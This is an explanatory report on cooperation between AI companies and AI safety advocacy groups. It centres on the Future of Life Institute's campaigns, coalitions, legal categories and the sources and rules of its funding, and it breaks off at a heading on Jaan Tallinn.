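# Partnerships between companies and AI safety advocacy groups

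## Who the advocacy groups are and how companies work with them

AI safety advocacy groups are non-profits that try to change policy or public opinion to reduce serious harm from artificial intelligence. Most want tighter rules for the companies that build AI, and some want governments to stop part of what those companies do. Companies still answer the groups' questionnaires, write software and tests with them, take part in forums with them, back bills with them and sometimes give them money. In this report, "partnership" means any such agreed cooperation, paid or unpaid, including donations but not public praise. The companies range from small security firms to frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models. Two frontier companies, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), appear in several of the main cases.

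The main risk in these arrangements is to the group's independence, meaning its ability to choose its positions and criticise a company without losing money, access or work it needs.

### Existential risk, and why some groups campaign

Most of these groups are motivated by concern about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. ControlAI's campaign page *Superintelligent AI* argues that superintelligent AI would be more powerful than any person, company or nation, and could arrive before 2030. It says that nobody has a method for containing or controlling such a system, so building one anywhere could kill people everywhere. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, adds the dangers of misuse by malicious actors and instability between states.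 The argument depends mostly on the claim about control. Someone who expects engineers to learn how to control these systems while building them has little reason to want a ban, but may still want safety tests and public reporting.

People who accept the argument disagree about what to do. Technical researchers work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Others test models for dangerous abilities. But a test result does not by itself stop a company from releasing a model, and research helps only if it is finished in time.

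The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit founded in 2000, focused on research for most of its history. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2024), wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent extinction. Bourgon also saw some new hope, because the release of ChatGPT had made policymakers more willing to discuss the danger. MIRI therefore put policy and communications ahead of research, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described the halt as lasting "a very long time".

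One reader objected to the change, replying under Bourgon's post that MIRI would probably gain little political influence and would mainly put people off technical work. This is a fair worry, since MIRI was known for research and had no record in politics. By December 2025, MIRI (2025) had reported growing contact with policymakers in Washington and Bourgon's testimony before the Canadian House of Commons, but governments have still not agreed to any such halt.

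### The groups

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), the central case in this section, campaigns for rules on AI and gives grants. The physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and two others founded it in 2014. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, FLI accepts no donations from AI companies, but it cooperates with companies in other ways, which makes it an example of partnership without corporate funding.

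The Center for AI Safety combines research with advocacy. Its *About us* page describes a computing cluster that supports about 20 research labs, and a statement on AI risk that 600 researchers and public figures signed. The page also lists advising industry leaders as part of the center's advocacy.

ControlAI, which operates in Britain and the United States, wants a ban on superintelligence. It says it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in four countries.

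Sneha Revanur founded Encode in July 2020 while still in high school. Qureshi describes its growth from a youth organisation into the leader of a coalition that includes conservatives, grieving mothers, Hollywood actors and AI safety researchers. Encode works mainly on legislation, including California's SB 53, which requires frontier AI developers to be more open about their models.

Public First Action promotes AI safeguards with both Democrats and Republicans. Its co-founders, Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, are former members of Congress from opposite parties. The group says it has raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026).

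Unlike the other groups, Common Sense Media is a child-safety organisation that advises families about media and technology. This section includes it because it had been pressing for rules on AI when it made a deal with OpenAI, and their joint campaign is well documented.

Advocacy groups have different goals, which limit the companies that can work with them. A frontier AI company can support a transparency law and carry on with its business, but it could hardly join MIRI or ControlAI in campaigning for a ban on superintelligence without giving up a product it hopes to build. Joint campaigns will therefore tend to form around milder demands, even if no company asks a group to soften its position.

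### Six kinds of collaboration

- **Answering a survey.** FLI's AI Safety Index grades AI companies on safety, and FLI invites the companies to answer questions for it. A company that replies helps a critic to judge it.
- **Sharing a forum.** The Partnership on AI brings companies and non-profits together as members. The Partnership on AI lists among its non-profit partners the Windfall Trust, a project that began inside FLI.
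- **Joint technical work.** Mithril Security, a French start-up, worked with FLI on tools for enforcing AI rules.
- **Joint products.** Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI, made a test of expert knowledge with the Center for AI Safety. Joint technical work may end in a prototype; here both organisations put their names to something that other people use.
- **Joint campaigns for a law.** OpenAI and Common Sense Media agreed to back the same proposal on children's use of AI in California.
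- **Donations.** Anthropic has given Public First Action $40 million.

One relationship can fit several of these descriptions. The types of relationship also differ in how much a group depends on the company. If a company stops answering FLI's questions, FLI's report is less informed, and FLI can say so publicly. A group that hired staff using a company's donation may have to dismiss them if the company doesn't donate again.

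### What each side can gain or lose

Companies can give advocacy groups money, sometimes in sums that are large by the standards of the field. Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action come to more than six times the $6 million that MIRI was trying to raise at the end of 2025, in its first fundraiser for six years. Companies can also offer engineers, computing power and knowledge of how they train and test their models, which outsiders otherwise have to guess at. When legislators debate a bill, a company's support helps to answer the complaint that it is impossible to comply with.

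An advocacy group risks its reputation by working with a company. Supporters may suspect the group of criticizing its partner less harshly, which does damage even if they are wrong. Staff may also become more cautious without being told to, because they know which meetings or grants the group would lose after a hostile report. If the group wants the company to stop building something, cooperation may also make the company look responsible while it keeps building.

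Working with a known critic gives a company credibility, because a safety test with an independent group's name on it usually persuades more people than one the company made alone. The company also gains expertise and learns early what campaigners will ask for. It may gain influence over the rules as well. Critics of these partnerships fear regulatory capture, in which public rules come to favor the industry they are meant to govern.

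A donor's motives are hard to infer from a list of policies. In announcing its second gift, Anthropic (2026) called for independent evaluation of powerful models, civil penalties, and government power to slow or block dangerous releases, all of which could cost it money. It also called for action against distillation attacks, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic would benefit commercially from that protection. A measure can serve both the public and the donor, so Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't prove anything improper, but it is a reason to look at who chose the group's priorities.

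Companies run risks too. They may give damaging information to an organisation that will publish it, or find that a law they supported restricts them more than they expected. If they fund a group and leave it independent, it may use the money to criticise them.

### Non-profit categories and super PACs

US law affects which of these arrangements a group can enter and how much the public learns about them. The two most important tax categories are named after paragraphs of section 501(c) of the tax code. A third kind of organisation, the super PAC, is a political committee that raises and spends money on elections.

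| | 501(c)(3) charity | 501(c)(4) social welfare organisation | Super PAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying on laws | Within limits | Unlimited, if related to its purpose | Not its function |
| Elections | May not support or oppose candidates | Some activity, if this is not its main purpose | Unlimited spending, but no gifts to candidates and no coordination with them |
| Names of large donors | Go to the tax authority; usually confidential | Do not routinely go to the tax authority; usually confidential | Go to the election regulator, which publishes them |
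| Examples | FLI, Center for AI Safety, MIRI | Public First Action, Encode, ControlAI's US arm | Public First, Jobs and Democracy, Defending Our Values |

*Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025), a guide for the US Congress, explains that by default, lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of a charity's activities, though the law sets no exact threshold. Most charities that are not private foundations or churches can instead choose a numerical limit, which lets them spend on lobbying 20% of their first $500,000 of expenditure, 15% of the second, 10% of the third and 5% of the rest, up to $1 million a year. A charity that spends $3 million could put $300,000 into lobbying, but only a quarter of that could go on appeals to the general public. Chung cites an estimate that less than 2% of eligible charities had chosen this option.

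Much of what an advocacy group does falls outside the lobbying limit. Non-partisan research generally does not count as lobbying, nor does testimony that a legislature has officially requested. Asking the public to support a particular bill does count, and courts have sometimes counted more general appeals too. The Center for AI Safety can therefore develop a test with a company without using up its lobbying allowance, while a long joint campaign for a bill fits a 501(c)(4) better. A member of MIRI's communications team wrote, in reply to a forum post by Roko, that 501(c)(3) status limited the institute's work in Washington.

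A 501(c)(4) can lobby much more than a 501(c)(3). The IRS, the US tax authority, allows it to make lobbying its primary activity, so long as the legislation relates to its programmes. Under rules in force since 2020, it must report the size of large donations but not the donors' names, which it must keep in its own records. A 501(c)(3) gives the names to the IRS, but the public normally sees them only if the charity is a private foundation, a type funded by a few sources. A company can therefore support either kind of group without the public finding out, unless the company or the group chooses to disclose it. Federal law requires disclosure of some donations given to pay for election advertising.

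Super PACs grew out of two court decisions in 2010. They may accept unlimited sums from individuals and most corporations, but not from foreign nationals or federal contractors, according to the Federal Election Commission's guidance, *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*. They must name their donors, but the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* (2016) notes that the named donor need not be the original source of the money. If someone gives to a 501(c)(4) that then gives to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the 501(c)(4) as its donor.

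Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticises Public First Action on this ground, because it sends money to the three super PACs in the table. In April 2026 the group had more than $50 million in hand. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, which had given $20 million by then. At least $30 million had therefore come from sources the public could not identify. The $1 million that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave directly to the super PAC Public First did appear in public filings, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

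### Four questions to ask of each case

An advocacy group's financial ties to companies include staff time, computing power and free access to models as well as cash. They also include the private interests of people in the group. A board member who owns shares in an AI company has a conflict of interest, a private stake that could affect their judgement on the group's behalf, even if the company has given the group nothing.

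A company can control a study without paying for it, by choosing the questions, editing the text or holding a veto over publication. It can also pay for a study and have no say in it. Control of a bill lies with whoever drafts it and can agree to amendments, while control of software may lie with whoever owns the code.

When a company funds an advocacy group, disclosing the amount and conditions often matters more than disclosing the donor's name. Anthropic, for instance, published the size of its gifts to Public First Action and a condition that the group may not use them to influence the election of any candidate. The timing of disclosure also matters, since readers of a joint report can take a payment into account only if they know about it when they read.

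A partnership can limit an advocacy group's freedom to criticise the company. A contract may forbid criticism, but a grant that comes up for renewal every year can discourage it just as effectively. The group's later conduct is better evidence of its independence than its assurances. If it attacks a partner's policy after taking the partner's money, it has at least remained willing to criticise the company. Silence is harder to interpret, because outsiders can't tell whether the group is afraid to speak or agrees with the company.

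## What the Future of Life Institute does on existential risk policy

FLI has no power to make rules, so it tries to persuade policymakers and voters. Its relations with AI companies have changed a great deal. In 2017 it invited company leaders to a private conference and asked them to sign shared principles. The programme for its large September 2026 meeting listed senators, union leaders, clergy and a researcher who had quit Anthropic over safety.

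### Agreeing principles with company researchers

FLI's early conferences brought university and company researchers together, first in Puerto Rico in 2015. FLI and the companies were on friendly terms. When several technology companies announced the Partnership on AI, Conn (2016) welcomed it as an "exciting new partnership" in *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe*, published on FLI's website. One of the Partnership's leaders, the IBM researcher Francesca Rossi, was also on FLI's scientific advisory board.

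In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a conference at Asilomar, California. Participants discussed draft principles for AI, and FLI kept the 23 that at least 90% of participants supported. The signatories included DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, Yann LeCun of Facebook and Elon Musk. They agreed, among other things, that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and that systems able to improve or copy themselves should be under strict control. The principles came with no deadlines, tests or penalties, so signing committed a company to very little. FLI still describes itself as best known for the principles.

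In August 2018 California's legislature passed a resolution endorsing the Asilomar principles by name, which is unusually direct evidence of influence. But the resolution only expressed an opinion and did not require any developer to change anything.

### The 2023 pause letter and the charge of distraction

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. FLI proposed that the laboratories use the time to write shared safety rules, with outside experts checking compliance, and that governments impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused to pause.

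FLI was now asking companies to accept a six-month pause, and the heads of the leading laboratories did not sign its letter. Two leaders of smaller companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, which made image generators, and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, did sign, though Mostaque doubted that a six-month pause was the best idea. Musk also signed, in the same month that he incorporated a new AI company, xAI.

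No leading laboratory paused in response to FLI's open letter, and no government ordered one to. But the letter did draw a public reply in April 2023 from a group of European Parliament members working on the EU's AI Act, who found parts of it alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed serious political attention. That October Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, invited FLI to give senators its views on regulation. FLI's influence on what politicians discussed is fairly well documented, but its influence on what they decided is much harder to show.

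The letter also drew the objection, which FLI has faced ever since, that warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI is already doing. FLI had cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, criticised the letter. They argued that FLI was taking speculative dangers for granted, and that regulators should concentrate on what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and releasing systems without explaining how they had built them.

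FLI replied that caring about future systems did not mean ignoring discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs, which also deserved work. In October 2023 it published a joint letter with Encode that proposed licensing advanced AI to address both present harms and future risks. The reply is good for rules that might help with both, such as compulsory testing or legal liability, but less good for a pause on training, which does nothing about a biased hiring system that employers already use.

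*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias or misinformation. The experiments did not test whether such warnings divert legislators' time or donors' money from immediate harms, and both seem more likely to run short than worry does.

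### General-purpose models in the EU AI Act

FLI's best claim to have changed a law concerns the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's first draft, in April 2021, regulated AI by its use, with strict duties for uses such as screening job applicants. It largely left out general-purpose models, which have no single use. FLI argued that the developers of these models should have their own duties, because a small firm that builds a product on someone else's model cannot fix the model's faults.

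The final Act of 2024 does generally require these developers to document their models and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. Its developer must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

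The dates give FLI's claim some support. EU governments were already discussing duties for general-purpose AI in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release drew wide attention to the subject. FLI also appears in the EU's Transparency Register, where lobbyists declare which laws they work on. The register can confirm that FLI lobbied on the Act, but not that it supplied a clause or changed a vote. Others also wanted these duties, including small European software firms that preferred them to fall on the makers of the models they used.

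The Act also falls well short of FLI's other demands. Companies may train models of any power if they complete the required tests and documentation.

### Federal advice and state laws

When the Trump administration invited proposals for its AI Action Plan in 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) framed its recommendations for a Republican White House. FLI's stated aims included protecting the presidency from loss of control over AI, keeping AI free of ideological agendas, and protecting American workers from replacement. Its recommendations included mandatory off-switches and a moratorium on systems that might escape human control.

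The White House plan published that July contained neither. It focused on building data centres faster and regulating less, with some support for research into how models work and how to test them. It also required federal agencies to buy only models free of ideological bias, which resembles one of the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) aims, but Trump's allies had already wanted that. Trump's endorsement of an AI "kill switch", which FLI reported in its May 2026 newsletter, may not reflect FLI's influence either, because many people were asking for one by then.

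FLI's preferred policies have done better in the states. It supported California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. A year later Newsom signed the milder SB 53, and within days FLI celebrated "a landmark moment for the AI safety movement".

FLI has also opposed attempts in Congress to stop states from regulating AI. One was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop in July 2025. State attorneys general, governors and child-safety groups had also campaigned against it, so FLI's effect on the vote is unclear.

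The Future of Life Institute (FLI) files lobbying reports with Congress and has been expanding its staff in Washington. Its April 2026 newsletter, *What does it mean to be "pro-human"?*, advertised two policy jobs there that involved building networks in both parties. FLI also reaches policymakers through other organisations. In May 2026, it finished an 18-month project with the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy non-profit, on how AI could worsen other dangers, including biological and cyber threats (Federation of American Scientists, 2026).

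### Autonomous weapons and the United Nations

FLI wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. In 2017 it released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about killings by swarms of small drones. In 2018 it organised a pledge not to help develop or use lethal autonomous weapons. DeepMind signed as an organisation, and its founders Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman signed individually.

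Nobody could enforce the pledge. In February 2025 Google, DeepMind's parent company, deleted from its AI principles a promise not to build AI for weapons, and Hassabis co-wrote the post that explained the change. The deletion did not in itself break the pledge, which covered only weapons that kill without human control, but it suggests how much a company's position can change in seven years when only a signed pledge commits the company to it.

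FLI has had more success working alongside governments. In September 2026 it co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the UN human rights office, the Red Cross and The Elders, a group of former world leaders. FLI says ministers and UN officials there called for negotiations on a binding treaty to begin that November, at a conference reviewing the UN convention on conventional weapons.

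The campaigners got part of what they wanted. The Science Diplomat (2026) reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* that governments agreed to start developing international rules after 13 years of discussion. They gave experts two years to draft the text and left open whether it would be binding. FLI's part in the campaign is documented, since it was a named sponsor of the forum, but the six governments that also sponsored it had a say in the decision and FLI did not.

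The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also wants an international agreement on advanced AI. That September, world leaders at the UN called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. FLI welcomed the call but wanted practical measures to follow.

### Court filings

The Future of Life Institute recently added litigation to its work, announcing an AI litigation hub in its September 2026 newsletter. In November it reported filing an amicus brief in the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI. An amicus brief is a written argument from someone who is not a party to the case, and judges are free to ignore it.

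The New York Times accuses OpenAI of infringing its copyright by training models on its articles. Richer (2026) reported in *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* that the US Justice Department had sided with OpenAI on 1 September, arguing that copyright law's "fair use" rule protects such training. The case was still open in November.

Copyright is only distantly related to human extinction, but it matters to actors and other creative workers, whose organisations FLI has been recruiting as allies. Any effect the brief has may also be easier to trace than the effects of most lobbying, because judges give written reasons and sometimes cite the briefs that persuaded them.

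### From a pause to a ban

In October 2025 FLI published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which asks for far more than the pause letter did, though it is much shorter. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks. They would lift the ban only once most scientists agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and only if the public strongly supports building it.

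Unlike the pause FLI proposed in 2023, which could have ended after six months, its proposed ban on superintelligence has no end date and places the burden of proof on those who want to build it. FLI did not specify who would measure the scientific consensus or how much public support would be enough, so anyone turning the statement into law would have to decide both.

The signatories included Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, but no head of a frontier AI company. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed, as did people from both sides of American politics, including Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice.

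### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

From 26 to 28 January 2026, FLI hosted a meeting in New Orleans to organise a coalition. Guests came from the American Civil Liberties Union, the conservative Heritage Foundation, trade unions, churches and parents' groups, as well as MIRI and the Center for AI Safety. The coalition's Pro-Human AI Declaration was published on 4 March. According to FLI's press release, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), the text came out of several workshops and the coalition ratified it in New Orleans. FLI kept close control of the framing. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), a web page for the meeting, labels the draft preamble as FLI's own work, and the published preamble is identical.

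One of the 33 principles repeats the demand of the *Statement on Superintelligence* almost word for word. Another shows how far FLI has moved since Asilomar. In 2017 the signatories wanted strict controls on systems that could improve or copy themselves, while the new principle calls for developers not to build such systems at all. Most of the others deal with more immediate matters, including labels on AI-generated content, tests of chatbots' effects on mental health, and criminal penalties for executives whose products cause catastrophic harm.

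This breadth partly answers the charge of distraction and gives a teachers' union a reason to sign. It also creates the opposite risk, that a legislator could pass a labelling law, claim to have honoured the declaration and do nothing about superintelligence.

No frontier AI company is on the list of organisations that endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The companies listed are mostly small and obscure, and many have little to do with building AI, including a travel guide, a facilities-management firm, a cybersecurity consultancy and a Beijing law firm. The length of the list is a poor measure of corporate support because several names appear twice and one entry is simply "Self".

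These companies endorsed a set of principles but took on no enforceable duties. Signatories of the New Orleans version were asked to agree only with the "spirit" of the principles. Project Liberty Institute, a technology policy group, noted in its endorsement that the provisions on liability and competition needed more work. The liability principles would cost AI developers the most, while a travel guide company can support them at no risk to its business.

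FLI then took the declaration to the public. In its *New Poll* (2026), 69% of 1,004 likely US voters wanted superintelligence prohibited until it is proven safe. Respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements, a format that tends to produce bigger majorities than questions with a middle option. FLI also ran advertisements, with a budget of up to $8 million, in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, which all had Senate elections that November. FLI's largest donor, Vitalik Buterin, has criticised this shift towards politics. The campaign group Ekō also collected signatures for the declaration, and by September more than a million people had signed it.

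### Working with the state of Florida

In the same month as the declaration, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute (FLI) on a training course for crisis counsellors and a statewide form for reporting harm from AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner. According to FLI, this was the first formal partnership of this kind between a governor's office and a leading AI safety group. FLI's co-founders Max Tegmark and Meia Chita-Tegmark also joined DeSantis at a public discussion of AI policy.

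FLI's influence is easy to document here because Governor DeSantis publicly ordered Florida agencies to cooperate with it. Florida does not sell AI models, so FLI was not helping an organisation whose products it might need to criticise. But DeSantis gained the support of well-known AI experts for his own policies, and FLI gained access that it could lose by criticising him.

The projects have little to do with extinction. Florida soon opened a criminal investigation of an AI company. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) called the investigation the first of its kind, but the timing alone does not show that it was connected to FLI's work.

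### The Pro-Human Assembly

FLI held the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September 2026 and counted more than 650 attendees. Curi (2026) listed the planned speakers in *Scoop*, including the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, the Democratic congressman Greg Casar, the Archbishop of San Francisco and Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot. The industry insider on the list was Jacob Coxon, who had worked for OpenAI and then Anthropic before resigning over safety.

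Some groups that campaign with FLI for laws to restrain AI companies also deal with those companies directly. Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, praised an agreement between teachers' unions and Microsoft that keeps students' data out of AI training. She told Curi that such deals were filling a gap left by Congress.

The two best-known speakers wanted different things. Stan (2026), in *Hit the brakes*, reported that Senator Bernie Sanders urged Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon thought Congress would be too slow and wanted Trump to use executive power, while cutting China off from American chips. Doing both at once would be hard unless the US used the chips as leverage in the negotiations. Trump and Xi met later that month. According to Axios, in *U.S. and China agree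 to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), they agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, which is much less than Sanders had asked for.

Sanders also provides the best evidence that FLI's demands have reached a US bill. Pekingnology reported that Tegmark spoke at a discussion of AI risk that Sanders held on Capitol Hill in the spring. In September, Sanders and Casar announced a bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. FLI had called for a pause in 2023 and a ban in 2025. It is plausible that FLI influenced the bill, though Sanders was also hearing from other researchers. The bill has not become law. Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause the day after the Assembly, but Curi was probably right that nobody yet knows whether these alliances will produce policy.

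### The Pro-Human AI Coalition

The Pro-Human AI Coalition, a more permanent organisation, launched on the same day. Its founders announced in Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026) that more than 50 organisations had joined, from technology, investment, research, philanthropy and campaigning. FLI's Anthony Aguirre is one of the coalition's five co-founders. Another is the businessman Frank McCourt, who founded Project Liberty to build technology that gives people more control over their data online.

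FLI hosted the meetings in New Orleans and Washington, but it shares control of the coalition. The other steering committee members are Project Liberty, the AI research institute Mila, Ergo Impact, and Omidyar Network, which eBay's founder set up and which has both invested in companies and given grants. The coalition's members include the Atlantic Council and the AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford.

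Members of the Pro-Human AI Coalition have taken on more than the declaration's signatories did. They plan to coordinate their policy work in the US and abroad, design an architecture for safe and open AI systems, which the coalition calls a "Pro-Human AI Stack", and increase demand for better AI products. A technology company or investor could profit from the last two. A firm that sells such products would have a reason to favour rules that suit them, even if it sincerely wants AI to be safer. The coalition was less than three months old at the start of December 2026, and there is no sign yet that anyone has used it this way. It will matter whose products the coalition promotes and whether the people who set its policies have money in them.

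## Who funds the Future of Life Institute and which money it refuses

FLI pays for almost all of its campaigning from one gift of cryptocurrency it received in 2021. Before then, it raised at most a few million dollars a year, and its best-known donor was Elon Musk.

### Musk and the early donors

In 2015 Musk gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) $10 million for research on AI safety. FLI used it to start what its *Finances* page calls the world's first academic grant programme in the field, and awarded about $7 million to 37 projects in the first round. So most of Musk's money went to researchers, and FLI was not yet campaigning against any company, including Musk's. Musk co-founded OpenAI that December. The gift became relevant again when OpenAI later tried to find out whether Musk was funding its critics.

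ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* lists figures from the charity's tax filings, which show only $2.1 million in contributions for 2015 and $13.5 million in total from 2014 to 2020. Musk may have paid in instalments, or part of the money may have reached researchers through another organisation.

Other donors gave much less. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute* lists the Musk Foundation, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Founders Pledge, an effective altruism group. The Effective Altruism Forum's page on FLI also lists $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, and $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. By 2020 yearly contributions to FLI had fallen to $482,000. It had $2.4 million, enough for about five years at that year's rate of spending, but not for a national advertising campaign.

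### Buterin's Shiba Inu tokens

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave FLI tokens that he had received as a gift. The creators of Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency that began as a joke, had sent him half of the supply to promote it, and the holding was soon worth more than $1 billion on paper. According to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*, Buterin expected the bubble to burst and hurried to swap some of the tokens for Ethereum's own currency, which he donated to several causes. He split the rest equally between FLI and CryptoRelief, a medical relief effort for India.

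Accounts of the size of Buterin's gift differ by more than $150 million. InfluenceWatch puts it at $665.8 million. That is nearly all of the $665.9 million in non-cash gifts in FLI's filing for 2021, which Intellispect's *Future Of Life Institute* itemizes. Buterin says FLI cashed out about $500 million.

Both figures can be right, because a charity normally records a donated asset at its market value on the day it arrives. Few people were trading Shiba Inu, so selling a huge block of it would push the price down before the sale was finished. FLI reported a loss of $123.6 million on asset sales in 2021, which leaves $542.3 million of the original value, and another $90.0 million in 2022, which leaves $452.3 million. Part of the 2022 loss may have come from other investments that FLI had bought with the proceeds, so the tokens probably raised between $452.3 million and $542.3 million, and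 Buterin's figure of $500 million is near the middle of that range.

Even the lower amount is more than 30 times what FLI had raised in its first seven years.

### Where the endowment is

FLI calls Buterin's gift unconditional and says part of it serves as an endowment, a pool of invested money that pays a charity's costs from year to year. FLI therefore rarely has to think about next year's donors when it takes a position. Buterin cannot take the money back or decline to renew it, and AI companies have no grant they could cancel if they disliked an FLI campaign.

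However, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) no longer holds the money in its own accounts. Its *Statements of Financial Position* record $372.7 million in grants to charitable organisations in 2022. After those grants and heavy investment losses, FLI's net assets fell from $537.1 million to $11.6 million in a year.

Some of the money seems to come back when FLI needs it. The Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* for 2024 show $21.1 million in donations, of which $21.05 million arrived as investments. On its website, FLI put its 2024 income from individual and new donors at $85,000 and said the endowment had covered the rest. The 2023 figures match more closely. Donations that year totaled $4,874,714, including $4,250,000 in investments. That leaves $624,714, of which one person gave $600,000. The remainder is exactly the income that FLI claimed for the year, according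 to InfluenceWatch.

The most likely explanation is that one or more related organisations hold the endowment and pass investments to FLI. FLI does have related organisations. According to its 2024 filing, one or more of them paid its president, Max Tegmark, $457,840, while FLI itself paid him nothing. The arrangement makes little difference to FLI's independence if its own directors control the endowment, but if other people control it, they could refuse to fund FLI.

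The endowment may also run down. FLI now describes the money as "funds functioning as an endowment", which charities generally use to mean savings that the board chose to set aside and is free to spend. If all of the $372.7 million went into the fund and it earns 5% a year, it would produce $18.6 million a year, enough to cover FLI's spending in 2024 but well under half of its spending in 2025. Unless the fund has grown a lot since 2022, FLI is probably spending capital and could one day need donors again.

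### What FLI spent in 2025

FLI's spending rose from $17.4 million in 2024 to $46.2 million in 2025.

| US$ million, rounded | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants to charitable organisations | 7.3 | 26.7 |
| Staff | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Media and outreach | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| Events and travel | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Contractors, professional fees, office and other | 3.9 | 6.9 |
| Total | 17.4 | 46.2 |

Grants made up 58% of FLI's total spending in 2025, so FLI is now a large funder itself. Groups that receive its grants may hesitate to criticise it, a problem FLI avoids with its own funders because it has an endowment. Its spending on media and outreach had tripled even before the 2026 advertising campaign.

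FLI takes the 2025 figures on its website from audited accounts, whereas those it first posted for 2024 were approximate and unaudited. But for 2025 it gives no income figure and reports only "limited fundraising", which is less informative about outside donors than the $85,000 it disclosed for 2024.

### The rule on donations

FLI refuses donations "from Big Tech, or from companies seeking to build artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. It says this "includes Anthropic, Elon Musk’s SpaceXAI or any other AI company". It also refuses "any government funding, either foreign or domestic".

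The first part of the rule is the oldest. The version of the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page with the 2024 figures had the same wording about Big Tech and artificial general intelligence, but named no companies and did not mention governments. The institute's list of frequently asked questions put the rule more simply, as a refusal of donations from AI companies.

The additions make the rule harder to evade, because it now covers named companies such as Anthropic even if they deny seeking artificial general intelligence. Naming SpaceXAI also puts some distance between FLI and its first big donor. "Any other AI company" is less precise, because many firms now sell something with AI in it, and FLI doesn't define "AI company" or "Big Tech".

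The rule also applies only to companies. Musk made his 2015 gift as an individual, and the current wording does not clearly forbid another. This gap has mattered much more since Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. According to InternetUA's *Сім засновників Anthropic стали казково багатими* (2026), Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth about $150 billion at the opening price. Many of its 5,300 employees also have shares, and observers expect huge sums to reach effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to give away much of their income and treats advanced AI as a leading danger. FLI says it is not part of that movement, but it works on the same danger and could easily receive such offers.

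Anthropic has also promised 5% of its shares to a new charitable fund. FLI would presumably treat a grant from that fund as Anthropic's money. A donation from an Anthropic founder is harder to classify. FLI could extend its rule to founders and large shareholders of AI companies, but it would then have to refuse money from one of its own directors.

### Jaan Tallinn's stake in Anthropic

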